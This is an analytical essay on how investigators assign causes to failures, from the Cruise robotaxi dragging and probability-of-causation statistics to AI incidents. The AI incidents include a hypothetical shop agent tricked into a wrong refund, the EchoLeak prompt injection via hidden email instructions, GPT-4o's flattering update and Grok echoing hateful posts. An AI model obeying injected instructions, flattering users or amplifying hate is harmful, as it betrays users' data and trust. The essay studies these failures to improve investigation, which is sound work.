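On 2 October 2023 a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in the next lane. The taxi hit her and stopped, but almost immediately started moving again, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical root cause and included the analysis in a filing with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024).

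Exponent calculated that, allowing for the delay in the brakes, the software would have had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact for the taxi to avoid hitting her. At that moment the taxi was 21.5 feet away and travelling at 18.4 mph, and she had only just landed in the lane. The software actually began braking 0.25 seconds before contact, which slowed the taxi by half a mile per hour.

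The Nissan had hit her 2.9 seconds before the taxi did. By Exponent's figures, a driver who saw that first collision would have had about 2.1 seconds to start braking. Exponent estimated that people typically take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided her. But it also wrote that the taxi might not have avoided her even if its software had reacted to the first collision. This is hard to reconcile with the 0.78-second limit, since a computer should need much less than two seconds to react. The published version is heavily redacted, so it may omit the explanation. Stanford CIS (2024), a centre at Stanford University that studies law and technology, notes the redactions and describes Exponent as known for working with defendants.

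The cause of the dragging was clearer. The software had wrongly classified the impact as a collision with the taxi's side, and after a side collision it was designed to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but the software did not recognise this because its map was mislabelled. Exponent called the first error the root cause and the second a contributing factor, although correcting either would apparently have kept the taxi still. The software had also intermittently failed to recognise that the object in front of it was a pedestrian, but Exponent used a counterfactual to rule this out as a cause. The software responded the same way to a collision with anything that was not a vehicle, so recognising her would not have changed what it did next.

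Exponent relied on data from Cruise and did not examine the company's safety culture. Philip Koopman (2024) used the published reports to ask different questions in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. A law firm hired by Cruise wrote that the accident would not have happened if the Nissan had not hit the pedestrian. Koopman calls this "narrowly true" but incomplete. The taxi had tracked her as she stopped in front of the Nissan, and its predicted paths for the two were consistent with a collision, but the software did not account for that possibility. She could also have seen the Nissan coming and run back in front of the taxi. A taxi that is safe only when other road users behave well is unsafe, even if this collision depended on the Nissan.

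California suspended Cruise's permit for driverless operation three weeks later, accusing the company of not disclosing the dragging. Cruise then issued a safety recall and made large job cuts. The US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were among the agencies investigating the following January, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

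### Can counterfactuals be disciplined?

Critics object that people can invent whatever alternative suits them, because nobody can observe what would have happened. Musio and Dawid themselves write that we can never observe counterfactual events or the "fact" of causation. The companies in these investigations also had reasons to prefer particular answers. Volvo's simulation made its brakes look good, Uber's made its new software look good, and Cruise paid for an analysis that attributed the first impact to another driver.

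Political scientists have the same problem when they explain a war that happened only once. James Fearon argued in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (1991) that they cannot avoid this problem by leaving counterfactuals out, because anyone who says that something caused a particular war implies that the war would not have happened without it. He argued that they should state that claim and defend it with principles that are independent of the hypothesis, and that the change they imagine must be compatible with the facts the argument keeps fixed. Fearon later added that the cause should be close to the outcome in time and space, because long chains of events are too hard to predict.

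Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed a longer list in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). They ask researchers to specify exactly what changes and what outcome they expect, check that their assumptions are compatible, and alter as few established facts as possible. The reasoning should also fit established theory and statistics and have implications that are testable elsewhere.

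By these standards, the NTSB's claim about the operator is strong. It changes only where she was looking in the last few seconds, and the rest follows from measurements of the road and the brakes and from research on where drivers look. Uber's rerun is a much weaker explanation because it replaces the whole software version.

A less obvious flaw in Volvo's simulation is that it imagines the Volvo brakes switched on with everything else in Uber's car unchanged. Both companies had said that the two systems could not run together, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. The claim has to be that Uber could have solved those problems first, as it did after the crash by changing its radar frequency and working with Volvo on the brakes. The simulation's result can be tested, though. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation,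 drove a standard Volvo of the same model towards a moving dummy with a bicycle, at the speed of the Tempe car. The Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it. Unlike the simulation, this test did not assume perfect sensors.

Exponent's claim about the first impact is harder to assess because outsiders cannot see all of the company's reasoning. The criteria also don't determine which alternative investigators should consider. Exponent compared the taxi with a reasonable human driver, while Koopman asked what better software could have done with the same sensor data. Two clear and consistent comparisons can still lead to different answers, so a critic can fairly ask why an investigator chose one of them.

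The shop's counterfactual is fairly strong because it changes only the index, which was assigned at random, and anyone can search the old index to see what the agent would have read. The weakest part is the claim that the agent would have refused after reading those passages. The shop can make that claim more credible by testing how the agent responds to the same passages. Investigators could not run a similar test on the operator in Tempe.

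## The view that failures have many conditions and no single root cause

Many people who study accidents distrust rankings like the NTSB's, which put the operator's inattention ahead of Uber's poor oversight as a cause of the death in Tempe. They accept that investigators can find out which conditions a failure depended on, but they doubt that anything in the facts makes one of those conditions the root cause.

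The fire on the *Nanticoke* illustrates this view. *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques* traces how the fuel escaped. A modification to the fuel filter's cover had removed a groove that helped a copper gasket seal. The ship carried no spare gaskets, so an engineer heat-treated the old one and reused it. Then a fire drill began, and the chief engineer kept watch from a control room where he could not see the generator. Reusing a gasket would not normally have had serious consequences. The leak and the hot engine part were both necessary for the fire, and neither was enough alone.

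### Reason, Leveson and Cook

The best-known image of this view comes from the psychologist James Reason, who compared a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese in *Human error: models and management* (2000). The holes in each slice open, close and move, and an accident happens when holes in every slice briefly line up. Some holes come from active failures, which are mistakes by people working directly with the system. Others come from latent conditions, such as poor design or understaffing, which may go unnoticed for years.

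Reason argued for looking beyond the last mistake because nobody can predict which mistake someone will make next, but people can find and repair latent conditions before an accident. He compared active failures to mosquitoes and latent conditions to the swamp where they breed. Draining the swamp works better than swatting the mosquitoes, because more keep coming. In the invented refund case, the last mistake was the agent's decision to pay. The latent conditions included a stray memo in the index and a refund tool that did not check whether a manager had really approved the payment.

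Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks that looking for failures in each layer can still miss the problem, because accidents can happen when every part works as its designers intended. Her examples in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) include NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. When the lander extended its legs, the sensors probably produced a brief false touchdown signal, as engineers knew they might. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs and the software both met their requirements, but the requirements did not cover how the two would interact.

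Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. Regulators, managers, engineers, operators and software each place limits on what happens at the level below, and each needs accurate feedback to do so. Investigators should ask which limit the system broke and why nobody enforced it. The shop's limit was that no large refund should go out without a recorded approval. The agent had the customer's word and a memo about managers' discretion, but no information from the order system, where staff record approvals. The tool then paid a valid request, as designed. Leveson also argues that a chain of events has no natural starting point. Investigators can always ask what came before, and they tend to stop when the evidence runs out or they reach something they know how to fix.

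In *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998), Richard Cook, a physician who studied accidents in medicine, called it "fundamentally wrong" to attribute an accident to a root cause. He argued that complex systems have so many defences that one fault rarely does much harm. A serious accident requires several faults, each necessary but not sufficient on its own. Cook added that such systems always run with some faults in them, so the faults an investigator finds after an accident were probably also there the day before. He thought people name root causes mainly because they need something specific to blame.

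Cook's argument shows that no single fault was sufficient, but it doesn't show that all the faults mattered equally. His premise is also less certain to hold for many AI products, because they have fewer defences than a hospital or an airliner. The compiler bug at Anthropic could spoil an answer without any other fault in the system. It still needed a suitable prompt and a server running the affected code, but few people would object if an engineer called the bug the cause.

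### How people choose one condition

Mill had already argued in *A System of Logic* that the real cause is the whole set of conditions, including negative ones such as a sentry's absence from his post. If a man eats a certain dish and dies, people call the dish the cause, although he might have survived with a different constitution or in better health. Mill called the way we pick one condition from the set "capricious" and saw no scientific basis for it.

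In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that the choice is less random than that, because people usually pick out either an abnormal condition or a voluntary human act. We blame a house fire on a dropped cigarette rather than on oxygen, because oxygen is also present in houses that don't burn down. But if a factory keeps oxygen away from a dangerous process and some gets in, we would blame the oxygen for a fire. What counts as abnormal depends on who is asking. A woman may say that parsnips gave her husband indigestion, while his doctor blames the ulcer that makes him react badly to parsnips.

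A voluntary act can displace earlier conditions as the cause. Suppose a smoker throws a lit cigarette into dry bracken, and the flames are about to die out when a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them. Hart and Honoré say that the stranger caused the forest fire, although it would not have happened without the cigarette. If a breeze had revived the flames instead, the smoker would have caused the fire.

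Engineers more often pick a condition they can change as the cause. The philosopher R. G. Collingwood defended this rule in *An Essay on Metaphysics* (1940) with the example of a car that skids on a bend and overturns. The driver should blame the speed, the county surveyor the road surface, and the manufacturer the car's design, because each should look for the condition they can control. *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques* makes a related distinction between the causal factors of one incident and the root causes that threaten future safety.

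The choice of method can also determine what counts as a cause before anyone argues about it. According to the same chapter, the developers of Multilinear Events Sequencing, a method for charting accidents, came to think that investigators should leave standing conditions off the chart, because these stay the same until some action changes them. A chart of the refund made this way would show the lie, the search and the payment, but not the missing check on the refund tool, since the check was missing all along.

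Preventing refunds, recovering money and explaining what happened each pick out a different condition of the same refund.

To prevent more wrong refunds, the shop should make the tool refuse any large refund without an approval in the order system.

If the shop wants its money back from the customer, the lie matters most, because the customer told it deliberately to get the money. A claim against the supplier of the index is harder, because the supplier can blame the same lie. Hart and Honoré make an exception when someone had a duty to guard against such an act. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), an English court held a decorator liable for a theft because he had left the house unlocked. The shop would have to show that the supplier had taken on a similar duty, for example by promising to keep obsolete memos out of the index.

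If the shop's staff ask why the agent paid this customer when it refuses most people who tell the same lie, the answer is the memo. If they ask why the shop lost a large sum instead of a small one, the answer is that the tool had no limit. Mill was right that the facts alone do not single out one condition, but the choice is no longer capricious once someone has asked a definite question.

### A framework for AI agents

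Ezell and colleagues apply this tradition to AI agents. They start from methods used in aviation, including one that classifies causes at four levels, from an organisation's practices down to the unsafe act. In their own framework, system factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data, learning methods, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and scaffolding (the software that connects the model to tools and users). Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information available at the time. Cognitive errors are visible faults in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. The term does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

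An investigator could apply the categories to the refund like this:

| | Possible factor in the refund | Records that would help to test it |
|---|---|---|
| System factor | The scaffolding gave the agent an old memo without its date | Change logs, system prompt, scaffolding logs |
| Contextual factor | The customer lied, and the tool could pay large sums | Customer's messages, search results, the tool's permissions and state |
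| Cognitive error | The agent treated a general memo as approval of this refund | Reasoning trace, replies and tool calls |

The cognitive error is closest to the payment, but it arises from the other factors. The boundaries between these categories are loose. The new index could count as part of the system or as part of the information the agent happened to receive. Ezell and colleagues recommend whichever category best helps people find a fix, which is the same rule as Collingwood's.

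Their list of records is the most useful part for an investigator. Companies should keep the inputs and outputs of every component, not only the model, so that an investigator can see where a conversation went wrong. They should also record the exact version of the model and the system, settings such as the random seed, and the state of each tool before and after the agent used it. Some of these records are soon lost. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues noted that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements under which the companies stored nothing. A reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, can be relevant to all three categories, but it does not always reflect how the model reached its decision.

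EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how much an investigator can learn without these records. An attacker could get Copilot to reveal confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public information that the scaffolding had failed to filter the email and that Copilot had access to the inbox. They could not tell whether the model had mistaken the instructions for a user's request or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway, and these two errors might need different fixes.

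Ezell and colleagues cite Leveson's work, but she would probably object to two parts of their framework: they describe incidents as arising from a chain of causes, and they have no category for the organisation itself. If a manager rushed the new index into use, that decision would appear only through the software that resulted.

### What official forms ask about cause

The two best-known official templates for incident reports handle multiple causes differently. The European Commission's draft *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) has one open text box where a company describes what went wrong and the "likely causality". In the final report, the company gives its evaluation of "possible root causes /causative factors". This wording is more tentative than the "definitive root causes" in the summary by Sidhu and colleagues, and it allows for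 several causes. The company must also state whether it has reviewed its risk assessment. The template includes a disclaimer that submitting the report is not a conclusion that the AI system "caused or contributed to" the incident.

The OECD's framework relies more on fixed categories. Reporters can mark the system as a direct cause or a contributing factor. They can also select overreliance, intentional misuse or human error, and then describe failures in the data, the model or the wider system. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions without enough guidance may produce uninformative reports. Fixed categories are easier to count, but reporters need some rule for choosing between "direct cause" and "contributing factor", and the choice encourages the kind of ranking that Cook rejected. The European Commission (2025) said in draft guidance that it was seeking to align its reporting with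 the OECD's where possible.

It is unclear whether anyone has to use the Commission's form yet. The form supports Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for most others. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems*, that duty began to apply on 2 August 2026 to AI in certain regulated products. But the amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones the rules that determine which systems are high-risk until December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. No system legally counts as high-risk until those rules apply, so a company could argue that it has nothing to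 report yet.

A separate duty covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones. The Act's rules on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Providers must track and report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Commission has published another template for these reports, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that the Act covered the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which had several contributing conditions, but may not cover future incidents. The shop's wrong refund would almost certainly fall outside both duties.

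### GPT-4o and Grok

OpenAI's account of its flattering GPT-4o update, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), fits this view well. The company wrote that the update combined several changes, including better use of users' feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The ratings probably made this worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Memory also increased the flattery in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

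Other conditions let the update through. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and the company launched anyway. It finished the rollout on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw the update three days later. This fits Reason's model of accidents, in which several defences each have a hole in the same place. OpenAI offered its explanation of the training changes as a belief. To test it directly, the company would have had to train versions of the model without each change, and it did not publish results from any such versions.

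xAI reported something closer to that test after Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic messages on X in July 2025. In a statement on 12 July, the company apologised and named as the root cause an update to code that ran before the model received its input. The update, active for 16 hours, had brought back old instructions. To find which of them mattered, xAI ran what it called ablations, tests in which engineers remove one part of a system and see whether the behaviour changes. It blamed three lines. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. As a result, xAI wrote, Grok followed the lead of hateful posts in a thread instead of refusing.

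xAI's experiments are better evidence than a reading of the posts alone. Journalists had suspected a different line in Grok's published instructions, which told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. But xAI did not publish how often Grok produced such posts with each line removed, and removing one line at a time can mislead. Suppose an update makes two changes:

| | Add one change to the old system | Remove one change from the new system |
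|---|---|---|
| The changes cause the failure only together | No failure | The failure stops |
| Either change is enough | The failure appears | The failure continues |

The first row matches OpenAI's explanation. If each of Grok's three lines had been enough on its own to cause the failure, removing one line at a time would not have stopped it, and none of the three would have looked like a cause. Investigators also need to test combinations of changes, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional change, so ten changes make 1,024 possible versions.

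xAI also said that the root cause was independent of the underlying language model. That is fair as a description of the code change, but the posts depended on the model too. Told to match the tone of a thread, another model might have become rude without praising Hitler. xAI named the condition it could repair most quickly, and the repair was sensible. Its statement does not show that the model's training made no contribution.

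### Does "everything contributed" help anyone?

A list of twenty contributing conditions may not help a company decide what to do next. It can also protect people who deserve blame, because when a failure has many causes, it is easy for nobody to be held responsible. Reason himself argued in *Are We Casting the Net Too Widely* (1999) that remote conditions, such as a company's culture or a government's economic policy, are often beyond the control of the people running the system. They are also present in many organisations that have no accident, so they do little to explain why a particular accident happened.

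Defenders of the third view can answer that investigators can still rank conditions by importance without naming a single root cause. Investigators can estimate how much changing each condition would reduce future failures, and start with the changes that help most for the money and effort they require.

The shop can do this with its own figures. Suppose that 24 of the 30 wrong refunds per 10,000 conversations under the new index, and 8 of the 10 under the old one, follow a false claim of approval. Making the tool check the order system would stop these. The options then look like this:

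| | Wrong refunds per 10,000 | Prevented |
|---|---|---|
| New index, no check | 30 | – |
| Old index, no check | 10 | 20 |
| New index, with check | 6 | 24 |
| Old index, with check | 2 | 28 |

The check comes first, and the shop can keep the new index if it is better in other ways. The benefits of the two changes cannot be added together, because going back to the old index prevents 20 wrong refunds per 10,000 without the check but only 4 with it. The shop therefore cannot assign each condition a fixed share of the failures by removing one at a time, although there are methods for dividing credit between interacting steps.

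This reply seems to me mostly right about prevention, but it depends heavily on the other two views, because the shop needs failure rates to compare the options and counterfactuals to predict what each change would do. When a failure has happened only once, investigators may have to rank the conditions by judgement. The ranking also doesn't divide responsibility for the refund already paid. Any one of the old index, a check in the order system or an honest customer would have prevented it.

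## What population rates say about one failure

Wrong refunds are three times as common under the new index as under the old one, but it is not obvious what that implies about the refund the shop has already paid. Statisticians distinguish forward-looking questions about the effects of causes, such as which index to use next week, from backward-looking questions about the causes of effects, such as what caused this refund. Mill thought that the effects of causes were "far more accessible to our study than the causes of effects". Dawid, Musio and Fienberg (2018), in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality*, think most later writers ignored this warning.

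The risk that something will cause harm can be very different from the probability that it caused a harm that has already occurred. Musio and Dawid use Nordic data on a Covid-19 vaccine and myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. A 20-year-old deciding whether to have the vaccine faced a risk of about 3 in 10,000. But if a 20-year-old had the vaccine and then developed myocarditis, the probability that the vaccine caused it was at least 0.97, because myocarditis was much rarer without the vaccine.

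### The probability of causation

To define this probability, statisticians give every case two potential outcomes. In the invented refund case, let Y(1) be 1 if the agent would pay a wrong refund in this conversation under the new index, and 0 if it would not. Let Y(0) be the same for the old index, and let X be 1 if the conversation actually used the new index. The probability of causation is then

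PC = P(Y(0) = 0 | X = 1, Y(1) = 1)

What Pearl calls the probability of necessity is, in this case, the probability that the agent would not have paid under the old index, given that it used the new one and paid. An investigator who cannot tell whether a case passes the but-for test can use this probability to express how likely it is to pass.

Because the shop assigned the index at random, knowing which index a conversation got tells us nothing about its two potential outcomes. The shop can therefore drop X from the formula:

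PC = P(Y(0) = 0 and Y(1) = 1) / P(Y(1) = 1)

The trial supplies the bottom of this fraction, which is 30 per 10,000. It cannot supply the top, because no conversation used both indexes. Dawid and colleagues deal with this by writing the known totals around the edge of a table and calling the missing number x. For 10,000 conversations at the shop, the table looks like this:

| | No wrong refund under old index | Wrong refund under old index | Total |
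|---|---|---|---|
| No wrong refund under new index | 9,990 − x | x − 20 | 9,970 |
| Wrong refund under new index | x | 30 − x | 30 |
| Total | 9,990 | 10 | 10,000 |

No cell can be negative, so x must lie between 20 and 30. The probability of causation is x divided by 30, which is between 0.67 and 1.

The same reasoning works for any two rates. With failure rate p1 under the suspected cause and p0 without it,

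max(0, 1 − p0/p1) ≤ PC ≤ min(1, (1 − p0)/p1)

The lower bound depends only on the risk ratio. The upper bound is below 1 only when the two rates add up to more than 1, so it rarely helps with uncommon failures. It would help with a very unreliable agent, such as one that failed 60% of the time without some change and 90% of the time with it. The probability that the change caused a given failure would then be between 0.33 and 0.44.

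### Why perfect data leave an interval

If x is 20, the low end of the shop's interval, the new index causes 20 wrong refunds and prevents none, and the other 10 would have happened under either index. If x is 30, the high end, the new index causes all 30 of its wrong refunds and prevents the 10 that the old index would have caused in other conversations. Both situations produce the same rates. A trial of ten million conversations would estimate the totals more precisely, but each conversation would still use only one index, so the cells inside the table would stay unknown.

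An investigator can narrow the interval to a single value by assuming that the new index never prevents a wrong refund. Then x − 20 is zero, so x is 20 and the probability of causation is 0.67. Tian and Pearl (2013) show in *Probabilities of Causation* that the usual formula, 1 − p0/p1, gives the exact probability only if this assumption holds and there is no confounding. They complain that people who use the formula rarely state either condition.

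The assumption is doubtful for a search index. The new index may have dropped one misleading memo and picked up another, preventing some wrong refunds but causing more than it prevents. A trial could refute the assumption by showing fewer failures under the new index, but showing more failures would not confirm it.

The shop's estimate of the risk ratio is also uncertain. With 10,000 conversations in each half, the confidence interval ran from about 1.5 to 6.1, so the lower bound on the probability of causation could be anywhere from about 0.33 to 0.84. An uncertain limit on a probability is awkward to explain to a manager or a judge.

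A missing record widens the range again. Suppose the log did not show which index the agent had used. Of the 40 wrong refunds in the trial, 30 came from the new index, so the probability that this refund was one of them is 0.75. But the new index caused at least 20 and at most 30 of the 40, so the probability that it caused this one is between 0.5 and 0.75. People easily mistake the 0.75 probability that the agent used the new index for the probability that the new index caused the wrong refund.

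### Long conversations and the choice of reference class

Now suppose the shop separates its long conversations, which make up 10% of traffic, from the rest:

| | Wrong refunds per 10,000, new index | Wrong refunds per 10,000, old index | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 30 | 10 | 0.67 to 1 |
| Long conversations | 210 | 10 | 0.95 to 1 |
| The rest | 10 | 10 | 0 to 1 |

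If the customer's conversation was long, the new index very probably caused the refund. If it was not long, the rates don't narrow the probability at all, because equal rates could mean that the index makes no difference in these conversations or that it causes as many wrong refunds as it prevents. If we assume that the index never prevents a wrong refund, the probability that it caused this one is 0.95 for a long conversation and 0 otherwise.

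This difference was not visible in the overall figure of 0.67. Of every 30 wrong refunds under the new index, 21 come from long conversations and 9 from the rest. The index caused at least 20 of the 21 and possibly none of the 9, so the overall bound is 20 out of 30, or 0.67. A bound for a class is an average over all the failures in it, so the probability for one of those failures may be well below the bound. This is also true of the 0.95 for long conversations, because one of the 21 might have happened anyway, and the rates would not show which one.

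*Causes of Effects*, by Mueller, Li and Pearl (2021), gives a more extreme example, about the share of people who would survive with a vaccine and die without it. This is a slightly different quantity because it covers everyone, not only the vaccinated survivors. The share is between 10% and 50% for the whole population. For people of one ancestry it is between 55% and 75%, entirely above the population range, and for people of the other it is between 0% and 25%.

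A case's reference class is the group whose rates an investigator applies to it, and every case belongs to many such groups. This case also belongs with the conversations in which the customer lied about approval. Those conversations account for 24 of the 30 wrong refunds under the new index and 8 of the 10 under the old one. The ratio is still 3, so restricting the comparison to them leaves the lower bound at 0.67. The shop could not have known without checking that length would change the bound and the lie would not.

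Matching the case on more recorded details leaves fewer failures from which to estimate the risk ratio. In a trial with 10,000 conversations in each half, long conversations would contribute about 21 wrong refunds under the new index and 1 under the old. A rough confidence interval for that risk ratio starts at about 2.8, which would put the lower bound at 0.64 instead of 0.95. If we matched on a few more details, the class would contain no failures except the one under investigation.

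Corradi and Musio (2018) try to make the choice of comparison group systematic in *Causes of Effects via a Bayesian Model Selection Procedure*. A person with k recorded characteristics belongs to 2^k possible comparison groups, one for each set of characteristics to match. Their method scores the groups by how well the trial data support treating their members as comparable with that person. This at least limits the freedom to choose a group because it gives a convenient answer. In a claim against the index's supplier, for example, the shop would like to use long conversations as the comparison group, while the supplier would prefer a different one.

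An investigator can apply these formulas within a class of cases only if the suspected cause doesn't affect which cases belong to it. If the new index returns confusing passages that make conversations longer, then sorting by final length compares different kinds of conversation under each index. The shop should check that about 10% of conversations are long in each half or, better, sort them by something that happened before the first search.

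### Doubling of risk

Courts still have to reach a decision. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, describe a case that more than three thousand women brought against Pfizer, claiming that its drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The women had to show that Lipitor could cause diabetes, and then that it had caused theirs. The court found it unproven that Lipitor could cause diabetes at doses of 10, 20 and 40 mg, but was willing to consider the claim for 80 mg. It then held that the women in two test cases could not show that the drug had caused their own diabetes.

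People often move from the general claim to the singular one by asking whether the exposure at least doubles the risk. In most civil cases, a claimant has to show that causation is more likely than not, which means a probability above 0.5. If the risk ratio is above 2, the lower bound on that probability is above 0.5. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) cites a 2004 federal decision in California over silicone breast implants as requiring a doubling of the risk to prove that the implants caused a particular woman's illness. The shop's risk ratio of 3 would meet that requirement.

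James Robins and Sander Greenland objected in 1989 to using the rule in reverse. Dawid and colleagues, citing them, explain that a ratio below 2 does not show that the probability of causation is below 0.5. Suppose the rates of wrong refunds were 15 per 10,000 with the new index and 10 per 10,000 without it. The index would then have caused at least 5 of the 15 wrong refunds but could have caused all 15, so the probability would lie between 0.33 and 1. A court that dismisses the claim because the ratio is only 1.5 treats the lower bound as the actual probability, which assumes without evidence that the index never prevents a wrong refund.

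Timing can hide causation in a similar way. Everyone dies eventually, so a court that asks whether a drug caused a death has to choose a period, or ask whether the person would have died later without the drug. Suppose the new index leads the agent to wrongly pay a persistent customer on Monday, when under the old index it would have refused until Wednesday. If the shop counts the customers wrongly paid by Friday, the total is the same under both indexes, although the new index caused Monday's payment.

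The rule is also crude when applied to groups of claimants, even if the no-prevention assumption is true. At a ratio of 3, the supplier of the index would pay for all 30 wrong refunds, although 10 of them would have happened anyway. At a ratio of 1.9, the supplier would pay for none of the wrong refunds, although the index caused nearly half of them.

*Psychological and Normative Theories of Causal Power and the Probabilities of Causes* (Glymour, 2013) discusses leukaemia data from southern Utah that show how much can depend on these points. The data compare children with high and low exposure to fallout from nuclear tests in Nevada. The high-exposure group had 30 leukaemia deaths in 691,300 person-years, and the low-exposure group had 16 in 590,100. The rates are about 4.3 and 2.7 per 100,000 person-years, a ratio of 1.6. The standard formula gives a probability of about 0.38 that high exposure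 caused the death of a child in the first group, so the child's family would lose under the doubling rule.

Glymour derives the figure from a model in which fallout can only promote leukaemia and acts independently of the disease's other causes. Without the assumption that fallout never prevents leukaemia, 0.38 is only the lower bound, and the upper bound is 1. It seems very unlikely that fallout protected many children from leukaemia, so the assumption is much easier to defend here than for a search index. The family could also point to the small number of deaths. A standard 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.9 to 2.9, so the data are compatible with no effect and with far more than a doubling. The comparison group also had low exposure rather than none. If fallout caused some of that group's 16 deaths, the probability that fallout of any amount caused the child's death is higher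 than 0.38.

Dawid and colleagues end their paper by sympathizing with a judge who learns that the probability of causation lies between 0.4 and 0.8. The judge could apply the burden of proof and rule that a claimant who cannot get the lower bound above 0.5 has not proved the case. But this rule decides who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, so the judge should not present the ruling as a finding that the exposure was probably harmless.

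### Narrowing the bounds

Because the refund conversation was part of the shop's own trial, the shop avoids a problem that most claimants face. A patient who sues usually chose to take the drug, perhaps because she felt especially ill, whereas people in a trial did not choose. Her potential outcomes may therefore differ from theirs. Dawid and colleagues require that an investigator know enough about her that her choice gives no further information about her potential outcomes, and they warn that this will be true only in special circumstances.

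Tian and Pearl showed that data on people's own choices can solve this problem, and sometimes do much more. In their example, the family of a Mr. A claims that a drug killed him. The numbers, which they made up for the purpose, are deaths per 1,000 patients:

| | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | 16 | 14 |
| Patients who chose for themselves | 2 | 28 |

Adding data on patients who chose for themselves whether to take the drug raises the probability that it killed Mr. A from 0.125 to 1. The lower figure comes from applying the standard formula to the trial alone, which suggests the drug is nearly harmless. Of the 2,000 patients who chose for themselves, half took the drug. According to the trial, 28 of the 2,000 would have died if none had taken it, and 28 of the patients who avoided it did die. They account for every death that would have happened without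 the drug, so the 2 users who died, including Mr. A, would have lived if they hadn't taken it.

This result is fragile. If 15 of the 1,000 untreated patients in the trial had died instead of 14, the lower bound would fall from 1 to 0. The calculation is also valid only if the trial and the other data describe the same population. A court would need very large studies before it could rely on such an argument.

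Information about a trait of the people in a trial can also narrow the range for the probability of causation, even when nobody knows whether the person in the case had the trait. If 30% of people who take a drug die, and 12% of those who don't take it die, the probability of causation is between 0.6 and 1. In *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis*, Dawid, Murtas and Musio (2018) imagine that half of the population has some trait. Of the people with it, 60% die if they take the drug and none die otherwise. Of the people without it, none die if they take the drug and 24% die otherwise. Anyone who took the drug and died must have had the trait and would have lived without the drug, so the probability of causation is 1.

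This works because the drug harms one group and protects the other. The shop's split by length does not have that pattern, so if the shop knew the rates for long and short conversations but not the length of this one, its lower bound would still be 0.67.

When people choose their own treatment, leaving out such a variable can make the bounds wrong as well as wide. Mueller and colleagues describe an observational study in which 68% of patients who took a drug recovered, against 54% of those who did not. If this had been a trial, those rates would mean that the drug caused at least 20% of the recoveries among its users. But men took the drug more often than women and recovered more often with or without it. Among men, 88% recovered with the drug and 98% without it. Among women, the figures were 1% and 11%. If sex is the only confounder, the drug caused at most 7 of 314 recoveries, or about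 2%. Musio and Dawid give an example of the opposite mistake, where ignoring a confounder produces a range of 0 to 0.47 when the correct range is 0.71 to 1.

Evidence on the steps between cause and effect usually lowers the upper bound. In a version of the earlier drug example, with death rates of 30% and 12%, the drug can kill only by changing whether a patient has a certain blood condition. The drug raises the share of patients with the condition from 2.5% to 25%. The death rate is 90% with the condition and 10% without it. So 22.5 of the 30 deaths per 100 users are among people with the condition, and the drug might have caused all of them. The other 7.5 are among people without it. The drug could have caused one of those deaths only by removing a condition that would have kept the patient alive, and the rates allow at most 0.25 such deaths per 100 users. The drug therefore caused at most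 22.75 of the 30 deaths, so the upper bound falls from 1 to 0.76.

The lower bound stays at 0.6. Dawid and colleagues prove that it never changes when the whole effect passes through an intermediate step that investigators measured in the trial but not in the case itself. The new index has a similar step, since it can affect the agent only through the passages that the search returns. If the shop recorded those passages throughout its trial, it might be able to lower the upper bound of 1 on the probability that the index was responsible. It could not use them in this way to raise the lower bound and so strengthen its claim against the supplier.

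### Dawid, Pearl and the two worlds

Philip Dawid, a statistician at Cambridge, and Judea Pearl agree on the bounds and agree that discussing the cause of one past event requires counterfactuals. They disagree about how much of the answer comes from the world rather than from the investigator's model.

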